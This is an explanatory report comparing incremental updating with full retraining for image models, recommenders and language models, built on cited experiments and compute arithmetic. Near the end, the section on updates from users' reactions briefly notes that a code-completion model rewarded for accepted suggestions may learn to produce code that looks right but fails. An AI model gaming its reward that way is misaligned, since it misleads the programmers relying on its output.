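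Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues tested whether the more elaborate methods were worth the extra computation. In their fixed-budget experiments, every method got the same amount of computation, so those that did extra work got fewer training steps. The baseline drew images at random from everything seen so far, in some tests with equal numbers from each category. Methods based on distillation, in which the new model also learns to imitate the old one's outputs, got two-thirds as many steps as the baseline. Methods that used a lot of computation to choose training images got half as many.

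In more than 1,500 GPU-hours of experiments, no method consistently beat the baseline. On landmark photographs ordered by upload date, the baseline averaged 35.7 percent accuracy and a leading distillation method averaged 26.4 percent. The final gap between them was 11.4 points with 40 training steps per update and 3.9 points with 400, so distillation was less accurate mainly because it had too little computation.

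These results are useful to a company that has already decided to update its model, since they favour the simplest method, but they don't show that updating matches retraining. The researchers also trained a reference model with t times the normal budget at step t, and it did better than all the budgeted methods on a shuffled stream of ImageNet pictures. Over 20 steps, training it would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 budgets instead of 20, or 10.5 times as much computation.

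### Seven yearly updates of an image model

In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) updated CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and got much closer to the accuracy of retraining. Their largest dataset had 12.7 billion captioned images from web pages collected between 2014 and 2022, divided into seven yearly steps with the earliest years merged.

If C is the computation for one update, seven updates cost 7C. For full-history retraining, the researchers allowed C in the first year, 2C in the second and so on, because the data kept growing. Over T steps, the ratio between the two totals is

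[T(T + 1)/2 · C] / (T · C) = (T + 1)/2

This reduces computation by a factor of 4 for seven steps and 2.5 for two smaller datasets with four steps. The researchers therefore fixed the saving in advance and measured how much accuracy was lost. The table shows results for a medium-sized version of the largest dataset. In the ImageNet test, the model had to name objects without training specifically for that task. In the retrieval test, it had to match images and captions from the latest year in its training data.

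| Method | Computation | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history retraining | 4.1 | 53.6% | 58.6% |
| Updating, all old data replayed | 1 | 48.9% | 57.3% |
| The same with extra computation | 1.5 | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Updating on new data only | 1 | 44.7% | 58.4% |

At roughly equal accuracy, updating reduced computation by a factor of 2.7, not 4. On the full-sized dataset, it reduced computation by a factor of about 3, and ImageNet accuracy was half a percentage point lower than after retraining.

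Updating on new data alone did badly on ImageNet, but it almost matched retraining when tested on current images and captions. A company that only needs its model to work on current data could therefore skip replaying old data, which would save storage and data preparation.

By this accounting, training the 2022 model on the full history takes 7C of computation, as much as all seven updates together. The saving comes from not training the six earlier models from scratch, so only a company that needs a good model every year benefits. If the company retrained on just the last two years of data, each run would take about 2C by the same rule, and updating could cut computation by at most a factor of two. Garg's group didn't test that option.

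They also tested networks that started from random weights at each step and used the same amount of computation as an update. On a collection of Flickr photographs, these reached 5.2 percent on ImageNet, against 29.3 percent for the updated model. This gap overstates the value of old weights, because by the fourth step the new network had received a quarter as much training as either the updated model or the fully retrained one.

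The experiment also bears on whether the warm-start gap persists on larger datasets. When the researchers trained a network on ImageNet in eight random portions, replaying all the earlier data each time, accuracy fell only from 80.9 to 80.0 percent. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues found something similar in 2024. After ten stages, an updated image classifier was about as accurate as a new one if it replayed all the earlier data, but about 17 points worse if it replayed none.

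### Reaching the same accuracy in fewer steps

Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars turned the test around by fixing the accuracy and measuring the computation. Let a be the final accuracy of a model trained from scratch on all the data, and s(f, x) the number of training steps that model f takes to reach accuracy x for the first time. Their speed-up measure is

L_r = s(scratch, a) / s(f, (r/100) · a)

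If a model trained from scratch needs 39,000 steps to reach its final accuracy and the updated model reaches it in 13,000, L₁₀₀ is 3. L₉₉ sets the target 1 percent lower. Even the model trained from scratch has an L₉₉ of 1.33, so a company that accepts slightly lower accuracy can save a quarter of the steps without using old weights.

The CIFAR-100 test used 70 old categories and 30 new ones. It combined four changes: shrink and perturb, a penalty that pulls weights towards their initial values, less frequent use of the very easy and very hard old images, and a learning rate that falls to its minimum in a quarter of the usual steps. It also included networks that started from random weights and were trained with the same changes. The table gives the best accuracy and L₁₀₀, always measured against the plain new model.

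| Changes | Updated model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3%, target not reached | 65.9%, 1.00 |
| Shrink and perturb | 66.4%, 1.20 | 65.1%, target not reached |
| Penalty | 68.6%, 1.66 | 67.9%, 1.51 |
| Fewer very easy and hard images | 66.7%, 1.31 | 66.6%, 1.31 |
| All three | 69.5%, 1.84 | 68.3%, 1.52 |
| All three and a quarter-length schedule | 68.3%, 5.32 | 63.7%, target not reached |

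Some of these changes improve training whether or not the network starts from old weights. Choosing images differently sped up both models equally, and the new model also got most of the benefit of the penalty. The old weights matter most in the last row, where a quarter-length schedule is long enough for an updated network, which has already learned most of the categories, but too short for a new one.

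The 5.32 speed-up overstates the saving because it compares an improved updated model with an unimproved new one. When the researchers applied the penalty to the new model too, the target rose to 67.9 percent and the speed-up fell to 4.34. The speed-up was 2.56 with a half-length schedule and 1.45 with a full-length one.

The paper's abstract lists savings of "up to 2.7x", and a chart gives the same number for this 70-and-30 split. No entry for that split in the tables is exactly 2.7. The closest comparable result is 2.56, for the half-length schedule, so the 2.7x figure probably describes a similar setting. The tables contain several larger figures, so 2.7x isn't the maximum.

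A new model trained on a half-length schedule, apparently with the penalty, reached 67.1 percent, more than the plain new model reached on the full schedule. A company satisfied with the original 65.9 percent could therefore save roughly half its computation by training new models better, and using the old weights would reduce computation by a further factor of two to three.

The measure also assumes that training stops when the model reaches the target. In practice the company has to choose the schedule's length in advance and usually runs it to the end, so a quarter-length schedule would cut computation by a factor of about four.

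The results are fairly similar on other datasets. With a half-length schedule, the speed-up over a plain new model was 2.9 on CIFAR-10, 3.1 and 2.8 on two subsets of ImageNet, and 2.2 on product photographs. The speed-up shrinks as the share of new data grows. On CIFAR-100, measured against the new model with the penalty, it was 2.65 with 10 new categories and 2.30 with 70. In another test, which started with 50 categories and added five at a time in ten steps, updating was faster at every step.

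These comparisons are all with retraining on the full history, and the updated model always had access to all the old images. The step counts leave out storage and the old model's training.

### Grubhub's 45-fold saving

Recommendation systems can save more computation than image classifiers because they mostly have to predict what people will do next, rather than remember everything they have learned. The largest figure comes from Grubhub, an American food delivery company. *Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (Egg, 2021) reports cost savings of up to 45 times after a switch from daily retraining on a sliding window to daily updates on new data only.

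A typical retraining job took three hours on 30 days of data, on a machine that cost $12 an hour, so daily retraining cost about $1,080 a month. Since 29 of the 30 days were also in the previous day's run, training only on the new day should reduce computation by a factor of 30. Egg doesn't explain how the company got a factor of 45 instead. Some models may have used longer windows, or the updates may have made fewer passes over each day's data.

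A 45-fold cut would reduce the typical job to $24 a month and save about $12,700 a year. Egg reports that the company saves hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in total, so the saving must come from many such jobs or from much larger ones. For one such job, 200 extra hours of engineering at $100 an hour would cost $20,000, more than a year's saving on computation.

Updating doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. In a test on 80 days of data, the updated model learned faster than the one retrained from scratch and reached a slightly higher peak accuracy.

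Grubhub also reports a 20 percent rise in the rate at which recommendations led to purchases, but this probably came from fresher models. In a separate experiment, daily retraining raised the purchase rate by 20.3 percent compared with never retraining, while weekly retraining raised it by only 2.5 percent. Any method that produced a good model every day should give a similar gain. Daily updates are therefore a better way for Grubhub to save computation than less frequent retraining.

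### Better models at Snap and Taobao

At Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, updating improved the models, but the published results don't report the computation used. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (Shi, Grotts and colleagues, 2025) describes models that estimate how much an ad changes each user's behaviour. The models learn from experiments in which some users see an ad and others don't. The researchers compared regular weekly training with weekly updates for 18 models in production. The two did about equally well at first, but the updated models did better after two weeks. Their average score for ranking users by the effect of an ad was at times more than double that of the regularly trained models.

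The updated models had also learned from experiments too old for the regular training data, so their advantage may come from this longer history. That would support the complaint that a short window leaves out useful knowledge. Yet when the researchers widened the window for ordinary training from 90 days to 180, the average score fell from 0.53 to 0.43. Old experiments may have helped as a starting point but hurt when they counted as much as recent ones. The two tests covered different models, so this is only a possibility.

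*TBGRecall* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that picks a few thousand products for each user of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Other models then choose which of these to display. Training the model on one day's data could take five days, so it fell further behind with every update. The table compares ways to deal with this delay. The hit rate is the share of relevant products that appeared among the model's 4,000 suggestions.

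| Method | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, normal training | 128 | 120 | 15,360 | 23.8% |
| All users, ten times the GPUs | 1,280 | 16 | 20,480 | 29.8% |
| A tenth of users each day | 128 | 11 | 1,408 | 29.5% |

In the last method, the engineers divide users into ten random groups and each day train on the last ten days of one group's behaviour. Every user's data still enters training, though some of it is more than a week old by then. Each training example is a long sequence of a user's past sessions, so training on every user daily would mostly reprocess old behaviour. Training on each user every ten days covers ten days of new behaviour in one pass.

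The method needs 14.5 times fewer GPU-hours than daily training on all users and loses only 0.3 points. This is a saving over another way of updating, not over retraining from scratch, because all three rows describe ways to train on incoming data. The result also shows that inefficient updating can waste as much computation as retraining from scratch.

Liang and colleagues also tested the older model that Taobao already had in production. A version trained from scratch had a hit rate of 23.6 percent, while the version that Taobao had updated daily for several years reached 26.5 percent. The new design beat both, even though it was trained on only a limited stretch of history. Its better architecture outweighed years of accumulated training, which weakens the case for keeping an old model because of what it has learned. The researchers don't give the computation for either version of the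 older model.

### Moving old weights into a larger model

One answer is to carry the old weights into the new design. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inherit4Rec* at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. They trained a small recommender on 18 days of data, enlarged it from 28 million to 74 million weights (not counting the tables that represent individual users and videos), and trained it on seven more days of data. For comparison, a model of the larger size was trained from scratch on all 25 days. Each day had about 50 billion examples.

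To enlarge the network, they make three copies of each hidden unit in certain layers. The copies keep the unit's incoming weights but get random outgoing weights that add up to zero. If a unit outputs 2 and its copies have outgoing weights of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the copies together contribute 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. The larger network therefore starts with the same predictions as the small one. Because their outgoing weights differ, the copies receive different corrections during training and can learn different things.

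Zhang's group reports a saving of 1 − 7/25 = 72 percent, or a factor of 3.6. This leaves out the 18 days spent training the small model and the computation needed to enlarge it. If the computation for a day's training is proportional to the number of weights, both stages of training would take 18 × 28 + 7 × 74 = 1,022 units, against 25 × 74 = 1,850 from scratch, a saving of 45 percent. The 72 percent figure applies to a company that already has the small model in service, and the 45 percent figure to one deciding how to train a large model from nothing.

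The enlarged model was slightly less accurate than one trained from scratch. The scores in the table are roughly the chance that the model ranks a video the user responded to above one the user didn't. The last column shows how much of the larger model's benefit the enlarged one captured.

| Prediction | Small model, trained further | Enlarged model | Large model from scratch | Share of benefit |
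|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing | 0.7545 | 0.7551 | 0.7557 | 50% |
| Long viewing | 0.7655 | 0.7662 | 0.7667 | 58% |
| Following | 0.8259 | 0.8272 | 0.8273 | 93% |
| Liking | 0.8293 | 0.8302 | 0.8307 | 64% |

Both the differences and the whole benefit of a larger model look tiny, and on viewing, the method that used less computation captured only half of that benefit. More training almost closed the gap, but it would also reduce the computation saved. The researchers later enlarged a model from 310 million weights to a billion and found it better than the original after 45 days, but they did not report a comparison with a billion-weight model trained from scratch.

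Academic studies often compare one updating method with another, so their savings are hard to use here. In *SA-CAISR*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) update a recommender using only its old weights and the new data, and discard old weights that conflict with what the new data suggest. Their method took 46.9 percent less training time than the best competing method and found slightly more relevant items. They also report better accuracy than methods that use the full history, but they don't measure the time saving against retraining from scratch.

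### Hybrid schedules

Several companies combine cheap updates with occasional large training runs, as Netflix does for its homepage model. The arithmetic for the electricity company shows how much of the saving such a schedule keeps. Suppose the company rebuilds its network every R months on a window of N months, and each update in between processes g months of data. The average amount of data per month is

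[N + (R − 1)g] / R

If the company rebuilds the model once a year on a twelve-month window and updates it on new data only in the other months, it trains on an average of 23/12, or about 1.9, months of data per month. This would reduce computation by a factor of 6.3, compared with the maximum of 12 without rebuilds. If the company also replayed one old example for every new one, the yearly rebuild would lower the saving from a factor of 6 to 4.2. A yearly rebuild therefore takes away a smaller share of the saving if the company uses replay anyway.

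Between rebuilds, a recommender also has to handle items that were not in its training data. *GenPage* describes how Netflix gives each new title or homepage row a generic starting representation for its type. During training, the engineers randomly replace a few known items with this generic representation so the model learns to handle unfamiliar ones.

Rebuilding only part of a system can make it perform worse. *Don't Rewrite the SID Map* (2026) examines a product search model that identifies each product by a short generated code. The researchers continued training from the same weights on the same 30 days of data, once keeping the old codes and once rebuilding them all. With rebuilt codes, the model found old products less reliably than a model that hadn't been retrained. For new products, the share of searches where its first suggestion was right rose by 83 percent, compared with 109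 percent when the old codes were kept. Engineers who rebuild the codes probably need to retrain the weights from scratch or for much longer.

A company can also refit its model only when the data show signs of drift. *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (Garcia, 2026) describes a small recommender that does this while recording new ratings immediately. On two datasets, its own criteria never triggered a refit, and it ran 2.7 to 5.4 times faster than a standard method with periodic refits. But on one of them, a set of film ratings, its error settled about 0.08 higher without refits than with them, so the saving there came partly from accepting worse predictions.

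### Why the savings differ so much

The next table lists the main comparisons. A saving of 4 means that updating used a quarter of the computation, or cost a quarter as much.

| Study | Compared with | Saving | Accuracy of the cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harun and colleagues, REMIND | One full-history run | 2.0 | 9.7 points lower |
| Garg and colleagues | Seven full-history runs | 2.7 | 0.6 points lower on ImageNet |
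| Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars | One full-history run with the penalty | 1.5 to 4.3 | Equal or higher |
| Egg | Daily retraining on a recent window | Up to 45 | About equal |
| Shi and colleagues | Regular weekly training | Not reported | Higher |
| Liang and colleagues | Daily updates on all users | 14.5 | 0.3 points lower |
| Zhang, Jiao and colleagues | 25 days of training from scratch | 3.6 | Slightly lower |

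Grubhub saved so much computation mainly because its old system repeated so much work, and the updated model apparently needed none of the old data to stay accurate. The image models had to keep recognising old categories, so they still trained on old pictures, and updating them saved much less. In the experiment by Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars, the new model was trained only once, so there were no repeated retrainings to avoid and the whole saving came from faster learning.

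Fixed overhead can further reduce the savings when updates are short. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a job that occupied its GPUs for 151.5 minutes, only 90 of them for useful training. Scheduling, starting the software and compiling the model took 51 minutes, and a restart can repeat all of these steps.

Suppose updating requires 90 minutes of training and retraining from scratch requires twelve times as much. If each also needs 51 minutes of start-up, the totals are 141 and 1,131 minutes, so retraining takes about eight times as long as updating. If the update needs only 10 minutes of training, the totals are 61 and 171 minutes, and retraining takes about 2.8 times as long. A company can avoid some of the start-up time by keeping the training job running or storing the compiled model. Otherwise, splitting a daily update into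 hourly ones could use more GPU time than it saves.

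## Whether language models can be updated instead of trained anew

Large language models are very expensive to train from scratch, and they become outdated. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This step, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding it for good answers. The pretraining text ends on a date called the knowledge cutoff, so the weights contain nothing about later events.

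Training a very large model might take about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the run takes 69 million GPU-hours and costs about $210 million. Repeating it every month would cost $2.5 billion a year. A few hundred extra hours of engineering hardly matter by comparison, so the choice depends on whether continued pretraining, which trains the existing model further on new text, produces a model as good as one trained from scratch.

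### Eleven years of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated a long series of updates. They used 114 dumps of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. Earlier experiments on general web text had at most seven rounds of training.

The researchers pretrained a model on 110 billion tokens from the May 2013 dump, then updated it once for each later dump. Their longest run used 440 billion tokens in all, with about 2.9 billion per update. Most of their models had 3 billion weights, and some had 1 billion.

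The comparison was with seven models trained from scratch, roughly one every two years. Each trained on an equal number of tokens from every dump available at the time. The first used 110 billion tokens, the last 220 billion, and all seven together 1.16 trillion. Updating used 440 billion. Because the models were the same size, the number of tokens is a fair measure of computation, so training the seven from scratch took 1,160/440 = 2.6 times as much computation as updating.

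The method that came closest to the new models combined two techniques:

- **Replay.** Half the tokens in each update came from the new dump and half came in equal shares from all the earlier ones.
- **A falling peak learning rate.** Within each update, the learning rate rose to a peak and then declined. The peak itself was lower in each successive update, so later updates changed the weights less.

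The table shows how far each 3-billion-weight model's perplexity exceeded that of the newest model trained from scratch, so lower figures are better. "Current" text comes from the dump the model has just trained on. The from-scratch series always uses its most recent model.

| Method | Tokens | Older text | Current text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating on new text only | 440 billion | 8.5% | −1.1% | 15.6% |
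| The same with a falling peak | 440 billion | 6.0% | −0.2% | 16.0% |
| Equal shares from every dump | 440 billion | 0.1% | 4.5% | 17.8% |
| Half replay with a falling peak | 440 billion | −0.2% | 1.6% | 16.6% |
| Half replay with a falling peak | 220 billion | 2.5% | 5.7% | 18.6% |
| New model about every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.3% | 3.8% | 17.7% |

Updating on new text alone gave the best results on current pages but caused the most forgetting. Taking equal shares from every dump almost eliminated forgetting, but by the last update only 1/114 of the tokens, about 26 million, came from the new dump. Half replay was a good compromise, matching the from-scratch series on older text and beating it on current text.

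Li's group also tried penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for older text. Perplexity on that text was still 5.7 percent higher than the newest model's, so the penalty helped much less than replay.

### What the 2.6-fold saving means

The updated model had two advantages over the from-scratch series. It was never more than one dump out of date, whereas the model trained in January 2021 had to be used until January 2023. By the end, it had also trained on twice as many tokens as the newest model in the series. With an equal 220 billion tokens, the updated model did worse than the series on all three kinds of text.

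A developer who needed only one model, in July 2024, would do better to train it from scratch, because that would take 220 billion tokens, half as many as the full sequence of updates that gave comparable results. Updating saves computation only for a developer who needs a current model repeatedly, as in the experiment on image models by Garg's group.

For such a developer, the saving could be much larger than a factor of 2.6. Once the previous version exists, updating it takes 2.9 billion tokens, while training a new model takes 220 billion, about 75 times as many. Training a new model for every dump on the same terms as the seven would have taken about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the updated run. Li and colleagues didn't train that series, which would have been more up to date than the one they did train and probably more accurate.

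A short training window saves the electricity company computation, but it wouldn't have reduced these costs. A language model developer usually has more text than it can train on, so it sets a token budget and chooses which text to fill it with. A single dump contained between 100 and 500 billion tokens.

The updated models also scored slightly lower on general ability. On 22 standard tests of knowledge and language understanding, the newest model trained from scratch averaged 50.6 percent, and the best updated model averaged 50.1. Li's group also took the May 2013 weights and trained them on all the later dumps at once, which gave 49.9 percent. That run had no sequence of updates to cause forgetting, so starting from old weights may partly explain the lower scores, though differences this small could be partly noise.

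### Where replay helps and where it hurts

Results on general web text hide large differences between subjects. Li and colleagues also tested the models on two question-and-answer sites, one for mathematics and one for programming (Stack Overflow), and on the manuals for the software libraries NumPy and PyTorch. The table again shows perplexity relative to the newest model trained from scratch, on text from about the same date as each model's latest training data.

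| Test | New text only | Half replay | Half replay with a falling peak | From-scratch series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 3.0% | −0.8% | −1.9% | −2.8% |
| NumPy manual | 7.3% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Stack Overflow answers | 4.6% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| PyTorch manual | −0.2% | 3.3% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

Mathematics changes slowly, and the dumps from before February 2016 were the most useful for this test. NumPy dates from 1995 and also appears most often in the older dumps. Without replay, the models got better at NumPy until 2016 and then gradually got worse at it.

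PyTorch came out in 2016, so earlier pages could not describe it, and replaying them left fewer tokens for PyTorch material. Lowering the peak learning rate over successive updates also hurt, presumably because the later updates, which contained most of the PyTorch material, changed the weights least. Stack Overflow answers also go out of date as programming tools change.

A developer therefore can't find one replay ratio that suits every subject. It could replay old mathematics pages but not old programming advice, or put dates on training documents so that the model can tell old advice from new. Li's group suggest adaptive replay ratios and dates as future work, so it isn't clear how much either would help.

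Models needed less replay than expected to retain factual knowledge. On tests built from Wikipedia, models trained without replay remained competitive even on facts that hadn't changed for years. Their scores on a given month's test sometimes peaked years after they had trained on that month's web data, probably because later web pages repeat many of the same facts.

### Updating models that are already in use

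This repetition may also explain why finished models hold up fairly well when updated. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six public models with 1 to 8 billion weights on dumps of educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff. Only 30 to 40 percent of the addresses in these dumps were new. The rest had been collected before, which gave the models a form of unplanned replay.

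The main update used 6 billion tokens, which for the OLMo2 models was about one seven-hundredth of the roughly 4.2 trillion in their original training. The researchers then asked the models true-or-false questions about news from after the cutoff. In the table, "gained" is the share of questions that a model got wrong before the update and right afterwards, and "lost" is the reverse. "Tokens per weight" is the approximate number of tokens in the original training divided by the number of weights in the model.

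| Model | Original tokens per weight | Gained | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 600 | 25.3% | 13.1% | +12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,900 | 16.0% | 14.2% | +1.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | 20.6% | 15.6% | +5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,000 | 18.1% | 13.2% | +4.9 |
| OLMo2-1B | 4,200 | 21.5% | 16.7% | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9,000 | 10.7% | 11.8% | −1.1 |

Except for Llama-3.1-8B, models with more original training relative to their size benefited less. This fits the evidence that long training makes a network harder to adapt, but the models also differ in design and training data, and six models are too few to show whether longer training was the cause.

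The losses are surprisingly large for a method that improved most of the averages. Across 191 comparisons covering all the models and settings, the researchers fitted the line

lost = 0.60 × gained + 0.025

On this line, an update that corrects 20 percent of the answers spoils 14.5 percent. An update must correct more than 6.25 percent (0.025/0.40) to correct more answers than it spoils. A company whose customers rely on particular answers should therefore test those answers after every update, even if average accuracy has gone up.

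General ability hardly changed. Average accuracy on 13 standard tests stayed within one percentage point for every model, although one model lost 6 points on a test of common sense. Most of the benefit came in the first third of training. For two of the three models, a broader set of 40 billion tokens was no better than the 6 billion carefully selected ones.

Öncel's group compared each updated model with the same model before the update. Their results are good evidence that a small update is worth its cost, but they don't show whether a model trained from scratch would have been even better.

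The researchers recommend continued pretraining before post-training, so each update to the base model also means repeating the post-training. In the two models they took through the whole process, the new knowledge survived the first stage of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. A later stage, which trains the model on people's preferences between answers, strengthened the gains in one model and slightly weakened them in the other.

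Low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, makes updates easier to undo. With enough additional weights, it worked as well as training the whole model. It used less memory but took about as long.

### How quickly old weights lose their value

These experiments hold the model's design fixed, but in practice developers keep finding better designs. If a new method can produce an equally good model with a sixth of the computation, last year's weights are worth at most a sixth of what it cost to train them.

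That figure is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to the number of operations used in training, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with exp(Δb/k) times less computation. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation used one set of methods to train models of several sizes. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the computation needed falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or about 6, in a year.

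At this rate, the computation needed to match a given training run halves every four and a half months. Li's updated model had a 2.6-fold advantage in computation, which newer methods would cancel in ln 2.6/ln 6 = 0.53 years, or about six months, if none of them worked on old weights. But the sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, depending on which Llama models they used to estimate k. They also warn that progress may be faster for large training runs than for small ones.

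Many improvements do work on old weights, however. The clearest example is better training data, which a developer can use in the next update. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs and training settings improved it 3.7-fold. New designs and settings often require new weights, but 3.7-fold over six years is only 1.24-fold a year, and at that rate they would take more than four years to offset a 2.6-fold advantage.

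The experiments by Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, ten million times fewer than the $210 million run in the earlier example, so four years is probably too optimistic. Old weights also retain what the model learned from poorer data. The figure for large models is probably between six months and four years, which is too wide a range to settle the argument.

Better post-training also raises the capability score without making the base model obsolete. Every model that set a new record in Ho's data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which means its post-training had taught it to work through problems at length. A developer can apply that training to a base model it already has. These gains make an existing base model more useful, so it is a mistake to count them as a loss in the value of old weights.

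### What developers reuse

Two leading developers recently released figures showing how this works in practice. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published a series of pretraining losses for OpenAI's models, which measure how badly a base model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) responded with the same kind of data for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

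The next table uses figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests. The companies measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
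| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have the same loss and were released within an eight-month period, so they probably share a base model. GPT-4o and o1 probably share one too, and o3 may also use it. Equal losses don't prove this, since two separate training runs could reach the same loss. If the models do share bases, the developers got large improvements by repeating only the later stages of training. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a better base model.

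In 2026, base models began to improve much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Anthropic's fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

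Pretraining may have improved faster during the slow period than the measurements suggest. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the comparison. OpenAI also measured the loss on a fairly small amount of text.

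A lower loss shows that the base model changed, but not whether the developer started from random weights, because continued pretraining would also lower the loss. Continued pretraining plausibly explains a small drop, such as from 0.250 for Fable 5 to 0.248 for Fable 5.1, while the larger drops more likely came from new training runs. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, so it evidently still plans a major pretraining run for a new generation.

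This pattern resembles the hybrid schedules in recommendation systems. A developer trains a base model from scratch, improves it several times through post-training, and replaces it when the developer can train a clearly better one. The time between replacements varies, depending more on the pace of research than on the age of the model's knowledge.

The less computation a training run needs, the stronger the case for training a new model instead of updating an old one. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that this count includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan still considers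 computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Reusing an old model's weights saves little of the computation needed for these purposes.

### Looking up new facts

A developer can also leave the weights fixed and have the model look up current facts, which is called retrieval. A chatbot that searches the web can answer a question about last night's election, which even monthly updates would not cover. Retrieval causes no forgetting, and the operator can correct or delete a document immediately.

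Searching adds computation to every question instead of to training. As a rough rule, a model uses two operations per weight to read a token and six to train on one. If a search adds 2,000 tokens to a question, reading them takes 4,000 operations per weight. An update on 6 billion tokens, as in the experiment by Öncel's group, takes 36 billion per weight. After 9 million questions, the update takes less computation than searching, not counting the search itself or the repeated post-training. A popular chatbot could answer that many questions within a day, while a company's internal assistant might never reach that number.

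An update can't be relied on to teach a model any particular fact, and retrieval can't supply everything the model would learn from months of new text. One page of the manual is enough to find the new name of a PyTorch function, but writing a whole program in the current style requires familiarity with thousands of examples, and the model may not know what to search for. Öncel and colleagues cite work by Dai and others in which accuracy on news questions fell more quickly after a model's cutoff, even when the model could retrieve articles. For most products, it makes sense to use retrieval for individual facts and to update the weights when the model's background knowledge becomes outdated.

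### Updates from users' reactions

Some companies use feedback from users to update a model's weights far more often than they could pretrain a new model. In 2025 the company behind Cursor, a tool for writing code, said it released new versions of its autocomplete model several times a day. The model suggests the next piece of code, the programmer accepts or rejects it, and the company trains the model further on these responses.

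The training rewards determine when the model makes a suggestion. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training then favours suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance and discourages the rest.

Retraining from scratch would be useless for this purpose. The reactions are to the current version's suggestions and become less informative as the model's behaviour changes, so each round has to start from the weights that produced those suggestions. The training mainly improves the model's judgement about what to suggest and when. It adds little general knowledge, so the company still needs a newer base model from time to time.

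Frequent updates can also reinforce bad behavior if the reward is badly chosen. Programmers sometimes accept code that looks right but fails later, and a model rewarded for such code will produce more of it. With a new version every few hours, the company has little time to notice the problem before the next round of training begins.

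## How much old data is worth

The other main objection to periodic retraining from scratch is that a short training window leaves the model with less knowledge. A window of length N can miss patterns that recur after a gap longer than N, such as slow price cycles, and rare events, such as severe droughts. It also prevents a network from building up skills over years of training.

Old patterns and rare events are reasons to use a longer window of data, because a company can recover them by storing that data and training a new network on it. Slowly built skills would be a reason to keep old weights only if a new network couldn't learn them in a single run on the same data.

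### What older data can add

Kumar and colleagues use information theory to measure what a learner is missing. They write I(A; B | C) for the information that B gives about A to somebody who already knows C. In these terms, a network that learns everything its window can teach loses

I(next price; older data | data in the window)

Old data is useful only for what recent data can't supply. Adding it never makes an ideal learner worse, but it often makes real models worse, because training usually gives a five-year-old example as much influence as one from yesterday.

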